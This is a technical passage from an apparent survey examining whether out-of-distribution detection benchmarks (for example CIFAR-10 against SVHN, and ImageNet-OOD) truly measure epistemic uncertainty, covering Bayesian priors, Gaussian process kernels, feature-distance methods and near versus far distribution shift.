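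Adding a class for "anything else" runs into the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards, porcupines, and a third class of cups and skyscrapers that represented everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more than they resemble cups.

### Foreign inputs with familiar labels

Most of the images in these experiments belong to new classes. But an out-of-distribution (OOD) input can also belong to a class the network was trained on, and then a confident prediction may be what the user wants. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, which counts data as OOD whenever their distribution differs from the training distribution. They warn that, because the term is ambiguous, people may believe they have made progress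 on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. A blurred CIFAR-10 photograph would presumably be transformed data, and photographs of cats and trucks from a different camera would be related data. SVHN fits best as complement data, since a house number belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Under the lemma, detecting any of the four types is the same task of telling two sets of inputs apart.

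Epistemic uncertainty has no such uniform relation to the four types. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) defines one kind of OOD input for which the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label given the image, p(y|x), stays the same. Such inputs usually come from altering the training images. A slightly blurred cat is still a cat, and a network that has learned cats well should label it with little uncertainty. But the perfect detector should still flag the picture if blurred pictures are rare in training.

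Engineers work to make classifiers indifferent to such changes. Li and colleagues point out that convolutional networks are designed to treat a shifted object much like an unshifted one, and that training on altered copies of images serves the same purpose. Using the network's uncertainty to detect these alterations works against that design. This conflict appears in outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a chosen set of foreign images. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, it improved detection of most foreign datasets but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the ten classes.

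### Uncertainty that comes from the annotations

Some recent work has dropped the benchmark for reasons like these. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) study the uncertainty that remains because training labels are imprecise, for instance because fifty people who labelled the same picture disagreed. Their classifier has two output heads, one trained on the least favourable labels the annotations allow and the other on the most favourable. The distance between the two predictions is the epistemic score.

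They give three reasons for not testing this score by OOD detection. First, detection concerns where an image came from, whereas their uncertainty concerns its label. The two can vary independently, since annotators may disagree sharply about an image from the training source but agree completely about a foreign one. Second, they think Li and colleagues' critique applies especially strongly here, because nothing in their training procedure links the score to unfamiliar images. Third, a foreign dataset doesn't record which images are ambiguous, so it can't be used to check whether the score has found them. They use selective prediction instead, reasoning that abstaining on ambiguous images should raise accuracy on the rest.

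Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is narrower than the usual one, which also includes uncertainty due to limited training data, so not all of these reasons apply to a Bayesian network or a deep ensemble. They ran the OOD test anyway, in an appendix, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Against SVHN, their two-headed network had an AUROC of 0.74 when it learned from another network's predictions, and 0.87 when it learned from the ordinary labels with 5% of their probability spread over the classes. The images were the same in both cases, and so was the density ratio between the two datasets, so the difference must come from how they trained the network, most obviously from the labels.

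### How the benchmark might be defended

A defender of the benchmark can accept all of this and reply that, in practice, a model's ignorance about an input usually coincides with the input coming from a different distribution. Wang and Chau's own appendix supports this reply, since deep ensembles separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.97 in two of their settings. This makes sense, because nothing in training forces the members of an ensemble to agree about SVHN's house numbers. If an ensemble disagreed no more on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images, most researchers would first suspect a bug in the code.

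This makes the test a reasonable rough check, but not a good way to rank methods that have already passed it. Suppose a network has failed to learn 10% of the ID test images, so that its epistemic uncertainty about them is as high as it is about the foreign images. A perfect epistemic estimate cannot separate these images from the foreign ones, so even if it separates the rest perfectly, its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A score based only on a colour difference between the two datasets could reach 1.00. In this example, a method can therefore raise its AUROC above 0.95 by becoming a worse estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In practice, Paplhám and colleagues found almost no correlation on CIFAR-10 between how methods rank at detection and how they rank at identifying log-loss regret.

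Another defence changes the task so that the classifier's errors count. A user of a deployed classifier rarely cares about foreign origin as such, and would like to reject foreign images and likely mistakes together. Paplhám and colleagues note that coupling the two changes the optimal score, and cite work by Xia and Bouganis (2023) and by Franc and others (2024). A simple version of the calculation shows how. Let π be the share of foreign inputs, c the cost of accepting one, r(x) the expected loss of the classifier on an ID input x, and ε the cost of rejecting an ID input. Rejecting x is then the cheaper choice when

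r(x) + [πc / (1 − π)] × p_ood(x) / p_id(x) > ε.

Suppose one input in ten is foreign, c is 1 and ε is 0.3. The docked ship might have an expected loss of 0.6 and a density ratio of 0.5, which gives a total of about 0.66, so the user should reject it. A rule based only on the density ratio would accept it, because it is more typical of CIFAR-10 than of the foreign set. A house number with a density ratio of 60 gets about 6.7 from the second term alone, whatever the classifier predicts.

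This task is closer to what people need, and it takes the classifier's errors into account. Guerin et al. (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue similarly that engineers should judge runtime monitors, the components that check a deployed model's outputs, by whether they discard wrong predictions. In their experiments, good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

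The coupled task still doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty. Because r(x) is the total expected loss, the best rule also rejects inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty, such as the animal whose label annotators disagreed on. A method can do well by estimating total uncertainty and how likely an input is to be out-of-distribution, without separating out the uncertainty due to what the model has failed to learn.

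The last defence is that detection may be the whole purpose. A hospital might only want an alarm when somebody feeds a knee scan to a system for reading chest scans. The AUROC then measures the right thing, provided that the foreign images in the test resemble those the hospital will meet. The first premise is unnecessary here because nobody is drawing a conclusion about epistemic uncertainty.

If the goal is detection, there is no reason to prefer epistemic scores. A small classifier trained on chest scans and knee scans would estimate the density ratio directly, and would probably beat a deep ensemble with a fraction of the compute. This works because somebody can collect knee scans in advance. But Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a representative sample of foreign inputs for a self-driving car, which may meet a different unfamiliar object each time.

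## Whether a Bayesian posterior should flag unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who propose a faster way to approximate a Bayesian posterior often report OOD detection scores as evidence that the approximation is good. This assumes that the exact posterior would detect OOD inputs well. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that it might not. They point out that if nobody knows how well the exact posterior detects an OOD dataset, an approximation's score on that dataset doesn't show how close it is to the exact posterior. An approximation could even score higher because of its errors.

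### What the model assumes before it sees data

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights, which the researcher chooses before training. Each setting of the weights gives a particular function from inputs to outputs, so the prior and the architecture together imply a prior over functions. The training data then make functions that fit them badly less plausible. The functions that remain plausible may disagree about an unfamiliar input, but Bayes' rule does not require them to.

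D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Suppose g generated the data and all the training inputs lie within a limited range. Enough observations from that range will rule out h, leaving the model with no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, including far outside the range. The inference is correct, because if one of the two functions must be true, data from any range can identify it.

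Two functions are an extreme case, but ordinary regression can behave similarly. Suppose a researcher knows that a label equals wx plus noise, but doesn't know w. The prior for w has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.1, and the two training points are at x = −1 and x = 1. Precision, which is one over the variance, adds up across the prior and the observations. The prior contributes 1 and each observation contributes x²/0.1 = 10, so the total is 21. The posterior variance of w is therefore 1/21, and the variance of the prediction wx is x²/21. This variance is zero at x = 0, halfway between the training points, because wx is 0 there for every w.

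A model with different assumptions can be very uncertain at x = 0. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and so determines how much an observation at one input reveals about the other. The popular RBF (radial basis function) kernel depends only on distance:

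k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²),

where l, the length scale, sets how far the influence of an observation reaches. The table gives the exact posterior variance for the same two training points and the same noise.

| Prior over functions | At x = 0 (the gap) | At x = 1 (a training point) | At x = 3 (beyond the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines through the origin | 0 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| RBF kernel, l = 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
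| RBF kernel, l = 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.61 |

Suppose a benchmark used inputs at −1 and 1 as the ID data and inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 as the foreign data. The straight-line model would get an AUROC of 0, because it is more certain about every foreign input than about any ID input. The RBF model with the short length scale would get 1. Both models use exact inference, so the benchmark can't be measuring the quality of inference. The straight-line model's certainty is justified if the researcher is right that the line passes through the origin, because the value at 0 is then known.

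The RBF kernel detects foreign inputs well because of the form of its posterior variance, which D'Angelo and Henning write as

variance at x = k(x, x) − Σ β_i(x) k(x, x_i),

where the sum runs over the training inputs x_i and the weights β_i depend on the data. For an RBF kernel the first term is the same everywhere. The second term resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates how common an input is by adding up a small bump around each training point. The variance is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. If the foreign inputs are spread evenly, this gives about the same ranking as the density ratio, the best possible detector.

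### Infinitely wide networks

Researchers can compute a network's exact posterior in the limit of infinite width. In 1996 Radford Neal showed that, with a suitable prior over the weights, a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider. Others later extended the result to deeper networks. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, determines the Gaussian process's kernel. D'Angelo and Henning used this result to study the posteriors of several architectures without approximation error.

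One experiment used 20 training points from two clusters in the plane and treated the task as regression, for which a Gaussian process has an exact solution. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. The kernel of an infinitely wide network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and are standard in image classifiers, also fitted the training data well, but its uncertainty did not follow the location of the data. This is because its prior variance depends on the size of the input and its covariance does not fall steadily with distance. A network with cosine activations has a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and it gave nearly the same uncertainty.

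They also trained on 50 points from two concentric rings. The space inside the smaller ring and the space between the rings contain no training data, so a detector should flag both. The RBF kernel and networks built from RBF units had high uncertainty there, but the ReLU networks did not.

The experiments were repeated on finite-width networks, like those used in practice, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior. Networks of moderate width behaved much like their infinite counterparts. The prior over weights also mattered. Two priors on the same architecture gave posteriors that both fitted the data but had very different uncertainty away from it.

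These results come mostly from problems with one or two input dimensions. In an earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge this limit and attribute it to the computation required. The later paper includes a test on images, but its results are less clear. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 examples to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 0 and 1, then tried to detect the other eight digits and pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

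| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC against other digits | AUROC against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, l = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, l = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, l = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel did as well as the RBF kernels, and slightly better on clothing. The paper explains that pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images show similar things. Some clothing pictures are closer to the training digits than some test digits are, so no length scale can make the RBF kernel flag all the clothing and accept all the digits.

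This weakens their case that common architectures are unsuited to detection, since an exact ReLU posterior easily passed the usual kind of test, with an AUROC of 0.995 against clothing images. It also shows how little the test checks, because the high AUROC did not reveal two problems. When they searched for the images the ReLU model was most certain about, the results barely resembled digits. One clothing image also had much lower uncertainty than one of the test digits.

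No collection of out-of-distribution datasets can cover everything outside the training distribution, so they suggest sampling inputs about which the model is certain and checking whether those inputs look like training data. The models they tried on digits would fail this check.

### Better knowledge can reduce detection

Priors that produce high uncertainty far from the data may conflict with priors that help the model predict well. D'Angelo and Henning show this with 35 noisy observations of a sine curve. A periodic kernel had an average test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, although both figures had a wide spread. The periodic kernel was also more certain outside the range of the training data, because a repeating curve can be predicted anywhere, and this made its uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

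They describe this as a trade-off between generalization and OOD detection. If the curve does repeat, though, the extra certainty is correct, and the model scores lower on the detection benchmark because of it. The trade-off may also be mild on real data. In the digit experiment, the RBF kernel with l = 5 had the highest test accuracy of the four in the table and the highest AUROC against other digits.

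*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the posterior is too uncertain to be useful. It compares a Bayesian network, sampled with HMC, with an ordinary network trained to find the most probable weights. The Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate on normal CIFAR-10 test images, but on heavily pixelated versions of the same images its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

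Izmailov and colleagues' explanation is easiest to see with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it never affect a prediction during training. The data therefore provide no information about these weights, and their posterior equals their prior. If noise later brightens the corners, the Bayesian network multiplies the new values by weights drawn from the prior. Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 and each weight has a prior variance of 1. The noise then adds a random amount with variance 100 × 0.25 = 25 to a hidden unit's input, which could easily outweigh the digit's contribution. Ordinary training pushes unused weights to zero, so the corners don't affect the ordinary network's predictions. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any pixel that is always zero, and argue that it extends to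 any linear dependency among the training inputs.

A benchmark might reward this behaviour, since random weights on the corners should make the sampled networks disagree about noisy digits and so help to flag them. But the digits are still legible, and a user would prefer the right answer to a flag. The posterior is uncertain because, under its prior, the corners might matter. A new prior designed to fix this gives low variance to the weights for directions in which the training images do not vary. It improved accuracy on shifted data, but presumably it also reduces disagreement about unfamiliar patterns in those directions.

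Deep ensembles had less of this weakness. On handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy while one of the Bayesian networks did no better than random guessing. So an ensemble can behave very differently from a nearly exact posterior under distribution shift.

### ReLU classifiers far from the data

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied how a ReLU classifier behaves as an input moves very far from the training data, to explain why uncertainty methods had failed to detect unusual groups of patients in medical records. A ReLU network divides input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function within each. If one feature of an input grows without limit, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits change linearly, and the softmax assigns one class a probability near 1.

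Suppose a network has two classes and its logits in the outer region are 2x and x. The probability of the first class is 73% at x = 1, 99.3% at x = 5 and 99.995% at x = 10. The network has learned nothing about inputs this far out, but its confidence grows with distance because the gap between the logits grows.

Ulmer and Cinà proved that four scores converge to fixed values in this limit: the maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the predictive entropy and the mutual information. The theorem also covers collections of networks, such as ensembles and posterior samples, so exact inference would not avoid this result. The theorem assumes that every feature affects every logit within the outer region. In their example with two crescent-shaped classes, this assumption failed for about 6% of the points they plotted.

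They conclude that such models cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, which is more than the theorem proves, because a score that settles to a fixed value could settle to a high one. Mutual information approaches 1 bit, its maximum for two classes, if half of an ensemble settles on one class and half on the other, and it approaches zero if all the members settle on the same class. In their plots, mutual information was lowest near the training data, and an ensemble trained to have diverse members did not show the same large areas of constant uncertainty. The theorem also matters less for images, because pixel values have a maximum. It applies more directly to patient records, where a laboratory value might be many times larger than any in the training set.

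### What happens as training data accumulate

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more ID data, while foreign images stay foreign. This objection depends on the posterior contracting, meaning that it concentrates on fewer settings of the weights as data accumulates. With unlimited ID data, it would concentrate on one setting, and epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input. Li and colleagues infer that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection.

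Li and colleagues trained a single linear layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using image features from a network trained on ImageNet. They estimated the posterior over the layer's weights with a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network without a posterior.

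Their score was the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction. A wide posterior helps this score flag unfamiliar inputs, because averaging over many different predictions lowers confidence. Suppose the gap between the two logits for an unfamiliar image in a two-class problem has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4 across the posterior. The averaged probability of the top class is then about 75%. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.4, the probability rises to about 95%, close to what a single network would give.

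A score that measures only epistemic uncertainty can still separate unfamiliar inputs from training inputs as the posterior contracts. In the regression through the origin, if the training set has n points at −1 and 1, the posterior variance is x²/(1 + 10n). At x = 3 it falls from 0.43 with two points to 0.00045 with 2,000. In both cases it is nine times the variance at x = 1, so an input at 3 still ranks above the training inputs and the AUROC does not change. The ranking disappears only in the limit, where every variance is exactly zero. However, the size of the variance will mislead anyone who compares it with a fixed threshold long before that.

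The experiment also leaves little room for lasting uncertainty, because it fixes everything except the last layer. A more flexible model may never become certain away from the data. With the RBF kernel and a length scale of 0.25, the variance in the gap at x = 0 stays near 1 however many points there are at −1 and 1. This supports de Mathelin and colleagues' view that a flexible enough model can stay uncertain outside the training domain. D'Angelo and Henning accept that such uncertainty can survive unlimited data but question whether to call it epistemic, since more data from the same source cannot reduce it. Young's split counts it as epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source removes.

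Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, found that more training data improved out-of-distribution detection. They generated small grey images of either pure noise or noise with a bright spot, and trained Bayesian networks to predict how bright the spot was. Their epistemic score was the spread of predictions across samples of the weights. They set a threshold that rejected 5% of in-distribution images, then measured the share of out-of-distribution images it rejected. As they increased the training set from 100 to 60,000 images, prediction error fell and this share rose, both for ordinary photographs and for images in which they had turned 40% of the pixels black or white.

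Detection could improve with more training data if the data reduce uncertainty about familiar images faster than about foreign ones. But the networks in this experiment used a simple approximation to the posterior, and both kinds of foreign image looked very different from the training set. Part of the gain may also come from longer training, since detection also improved with more passes through the data. Detection can therefore improve over a realistic range of training sizes, but it can also get worse, as Li and colleagues' result shows. Neither paper establishes which is more common for large image classifiers.

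### Whether the limit matters in practice

A defender of the benchmark can reply that real networks never reach the limit of infinite data. Modern classifiers often have many more weights than training images, and the posterior over some weights, such as those connected to the always-black corners of the digit images, would not contract even with endless data. The argument from the limit establishes that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different properties, but not how often an input has one without the other in a network trained on 50,000 images.

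The defender can also question whether epistemic uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data. If no model in the family is correct, the posterior will then concentrate on the best of the wrong models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the remaining error "model uncertainty" and count it as epistemic. D'Angelo and Henning mention this source of uncertainty but leave it out of their analysis, and Li and colleagues use mutual information, which also omits it.

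This reply defends the concept of epistemic uncertainty against the argument, but it does not defend the scores that researchers compute. If mutual information leaves out the uncertainty due to a wrong model family, it will be too low on the unfamiliar inputs where that family fails. A high AUROC would not show that the score had captured this uncertainty, since the score might be responding to something else.

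### Building in distance from the data

If the usual priors do not guarantee uncertainty far from the training data, an engineer can require it directly. Three well-known methods do this with a single trained network: deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). They measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. This avoids the problem with pixel distances, since a network's features should put two pictures of cats close together even if their pixels differ.

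DUQ replaces the softmax layer with an RBF function of the distance, in feature space, between the input and a stored central point for each class. The output for a class is near 1 if the input is close to that class's point and near 0 if it is far away. The network predicts the class with the highest output, and treats the prediction as uncertain if that output is low. Unlike softmax probabilities, the outputs don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low.

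SNGP computes a posterior only for the last layer, which it replaces with an approximate Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. As in the regression example, the variance is small near the training features and returns to its prior value far from them. SNGP uses this variance to lower the confidence of its predictions.

DDU keeps the softmax layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the combined density as its epistemic score, with low density indicating high uncertainty. The score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, and it requires no posterior over the weights.

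Distance in feature space is useful only if the network keeps different inputs apart. Ordinary training does not require this. In Li and colleagues' network, the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. SNGP and DDU counter this problem, called feature collapse, with spectral normalization, while DUQ penalises the network during training if its outputs respond too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input.

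The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Spectral normalization rescales the weights to keep this factor below a chosen limit. The method relies on residual connections, in which a block of layers adds its output g(x) to its input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, and c is below 1, two inputs a distance d apart will be between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart after the block. With c = 0.5, inputs 10 apart end up between 5 and 15 apart, so they cannot collapse to the same point. The upper bound keeps small changes to an image from moving its features a long way.

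The guarantee weakens with depth. After ten blocks with c = 0.5, the lower bound is 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the original distance. Layers that output fewer numbers than they receive can also map different inputs to the same output, whatever their spectral norm. Spectral normalization therefore helps the network preserve distances but doesn't ensure that it preserves the ones that matter to a user.

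When DUQ, DDU and SNGP detect unfamiliar images well, the result supports their designers' assumption that confidence should fall with distance in the network's feature space. It does not show better Bayesian inference, because DUQ and DDU have no posterior over the weights and SNGP has one for only its last layer. The assumption is reasonable for house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but less reasonable for unfamiliar images that the network can still label correctly, such as a slightly blurred cat.

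A Bayesian could answer that choosing a good prior is part of good inference, and that a prior with high uncertainty far from the data often expresses what people believe about unfamiliar inputs. But then the benchmark tests the prior and the inference method together, and a researcher who changes both cannot tell which one raised the score. Even with a fixed prior and architecture, a higher score is evidence that one inference method is better than another only where the exact posterior is known to detect unfamiliar inputs well. D'Angelo and Henning suggest finding such cases first, then using OOD detection to compare approximations.

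## Near and far distribution shift

The benchmark's second premise is that its out-of-distribution datasets represent the inputs a model will meet from other sources. Whether SVHN does this for a CIFAR-10 network depends on how the two datasets differ, and a detector could pick up some of those differences without measuring epistemic uncertainty.

### House numbers against animals and vehicles

An SVHN image is a tight crop of a house number, usually with a digit in the middle, two or three main colours, and a smooth background such as a painted wall or a metal plate. A CIFAR-10 photograph shows a whole animal or vehicle, often with fine texture from fur, leaves, water or gravel. Simple pixel measurements, such as the average difference between neighbouring pixels, should capture much of how the datasets differ.

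Suppose one such measurement is normally distributed in each dataset, with equal standard deviations and means two standard deviations apart. Ranking images by this measurement alone would give an AUROC of 0.92. Adding a second, independent measurement that separates the datasets equally well would raise it to 0.98, the AUROC that deep ensembles achieved against SVHN in one of Wang and Chau's settings. The gaps are hypothetical. Neither measurement involves a classifier, so the AUROC would be no evidence about what a classifier has failed to learn.

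Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *ImageNet-OOD* that some common uncertainty scores respond to cues like these. They computed seven detection scores on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing that would make one image more familiar than another, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. Instead, the scores flagged heavily blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD and rated very noisy ones as more typical than the originals. They stayed near chance on ordinary photographs of new classes.

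Yang and colleagues did not test SVHN, but its images, like blurred photographs, have little fine detail, so a similar effect is plausible. Their scores came from single networks, and disagreement within a deep ensemble might behave differently. Pixel statistics can also shift a score in the wrong direction, since some generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher probability to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

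CIFAR-100 is a harder out-of-distribution set for a network trained on CIFAR-10. It comes from the same large collection of small web images, so pixel statistics help much less. Its hundred classes include wolves, foxes, buses and pickup trucks, and the network has to treat a wolf differently from a dog. In the reverse test, the network is trained on CIFAR-100, including its wolves and buses, and the out-of-distribution images include dogs and automobiles from CIFAR-10.

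*FlowCon* (2024) describes CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 as a mixture of near and far shift because the datasets share classes. This overlap is a problem because a CIFAR-10 network that confidently labels a CIFAR-100 pickup truck as a truck is not obviously mistaken, but the benchmark counts its confidence as a failure.

### Three ways to define nearness

Near OOD data resemble the training data and far OOD data do not, but researchers measure resemblance in different ways. Most often the benchmark's designer decides. The widely used OpenOOD benchmark sorts its OOD datasets into the two groups, and its far group for ImageNet contains plants from iNaturalist, the textures dataset, and OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) follows this arrangement and uses the NINCO dataset for near shift. In the probly benchmark,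 Hofman and colleagues pair NINCO with SSB-hard, whose designers chose classes by their distance from ImageNet's classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings.

These groups describe subject matter, and they predict difficulty only loosely. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

| ID data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
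|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.760 | 0.852 |

For the CIFAR-100 network, the far datasets were harder to detect than the near ones.

A second approach measures how easily a classifier confuses the two datasets. Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the confusion log probability to quantify how hard a detection task is. For example, if a classifier trained on the classes of both datasets gives OOD images an average probability of 10% of belonging to an ID class, the natural log of that probability is −2.3. If the average is 0.01%, the log is −9.2, and the OOD set is much farther from the ID set. Winkens and colleagues reported that their training method helped most on near classes, which had been especially hard for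 earlier methods.

The third approach uses distance in a network's feature space. Yang and colleagues took a network trained without labels on a separate collection of photographs and measured how far each foreign image lay from its closest ImageNet image. Detection improved with distance. They also compared new classes with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of classes the classifier already knows. At similar distances, three recent scores detected the renditions more easily than the new classes, so distance alone did not determine how difficult an image was to detect.

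The three definitions give different results in unusual cases. A designer who judges by subject would not call a badly blurred cat foreign to a CIFAR-10 network at all. A classifier with both datasets' classes would probably still answer "cat", which makes the image as near as possible. Yet the blur might move the image's features far from those of any training image.

Whether a new breed of dog is a new class depends on the labels. CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, so the breed is not a new class there. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds, so a missing breed is a new class and would count as near under any of the definitions. Even the labels may not be enough to decide. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which might in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. Such a classifier could treat a cat as an ordinary animal, even though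 the cat's label is new.

The textures experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that the logit scores performed at about chance on the "striped" class, which designers treat as far from ImageNet because a striped texture may show no object at all. The scores may have done poorly partly because many of these images are photographs of zebras, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?* that zebra is an ImageNet class. Some of the networks' confidence may therefore have been correct.

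### New classes and altered images

Under semantic shift, the new images belong to classes absent from training, as when a CIFAR-10 network is shown a wolf, so every label the network can give is wrong. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the training classes still apply, as with a slightly blurred cat or a charcoal drawing of a dog. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both its classes and its kind of image, so a high AUROC against it doesn't show which shift the score responded to.

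ImageNet-OOD is an attempt to isolate semantic shift. Yang and colleagues took its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come, so that the two datasets would have the same general look. They removed classes that contain or fall under a training class, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the training class "ice cream". They also spent about 20 hours selecting classes by hand, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

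The next table shows average AUROCs over 13 networks for four of the nine scores. Max-Logit uses the highest logit, while ViM and ASH-B also use the network's features. In the last column, ImageNet-R renditions count as ID because their classes are known, so a detector of new classes should score well above 0.5.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
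|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |

Against OpenImage-O, the newer scores beat the softmax baseline by three to six points. Against ImageNet-OOD, none of the eight alternatives beat it by as much as one point. In the last column, all four scores gave cartoons of known classes higher uncertainty, on average, than photographs of new classes, and the newer scores did this more strongly than the baseline. The newer scores' gains on OpenImage-O may therefore come from covariate shift, since its images came from a different source and were collected by a different procedure. Its classes may also be farther from ImageNet's, which could explain the gains too, and the table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

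One ostrich photograph shows this sensitivity on a small scale. A network classified it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and the softmax score and three newer scores all ranked it as more typical than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the photograph. The ostrich was still plainly recognizable, and the network still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. The softmax score ranked it as more typical than about 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but two of the newer scores, ViM and ReAct, ranked it above only 61%.

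A good classifier should often generalize across changes like this. A system for reading chest scans that is installed in a second hospital should still recognise pneumonia on the new scanner, and it would be useless if it raised an alarm on every image. Li and colleagues also distinguish detecting a shift from coping with it, and give the example of typed digits shown to a network trained on handwriting.

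Training a network to detect out-of-distribution inputs can reduce its accuracy under covariate shift. Outlier exposure lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under such shift by over 10%. The method adds a second term to the training loss, which is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability on images chosen as outliers. For a ten-class network, the added loss on such an image is 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each, but 2.30 if every class gets 10%. Training therefore flattens the network's predictions on these images.

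Li and colleagues used small photographs of other classes as the outliers. They found that accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, on images of the same classes from two other collections, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression. Detection did not improve on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look little like the outlier photographs.

On a benchmark of new classes, this network would count as an improvement in uncertainty estimation. But it is a worse model for many uses, because it has learned to assign high uncertainty to pictures it could have labelled.

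Detecting covariate shift is useful when the network gets the altered images wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured failure detection, which is how well a score separates correct predictions from errors, with every image from a new class counted as an error. The plain softmax probability did better than all eight alternatives on every dataset. On ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, for instance, it scored 0.869 and Max-Logit scored 0.841, although Max-Logit was slightly better at detecting new classes.

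They traced the reversal to the ID images that the network misclassifies. Max-Logit ranked the foreign images almost exactly as the softmax score did, but it rated the misclassified ImageNet images as more typical. This raises the AUROC for detecting new classes, because the misclassified images are ID. It also makes the score worse at identifying where the network has failed to learn, which is the purpose of an epistemic score. A method can therefore improve on the benchmark by becoming more confident about the network's mistakes.

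### Known objects in foreign datasets

Some images that researchers count as OOD contain objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of twelve datasets used as OOD test sets for ImageNet, ignoring unclear cases. The table lists some results.

| Dataset | Contents | Share containing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
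| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | Classes close to ImageNet's in WordNet | 41.6% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied web photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plant species | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as when Places includes hayfields and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases the picture happens to contain an ImageNet object, such as a plate beside a table knife.

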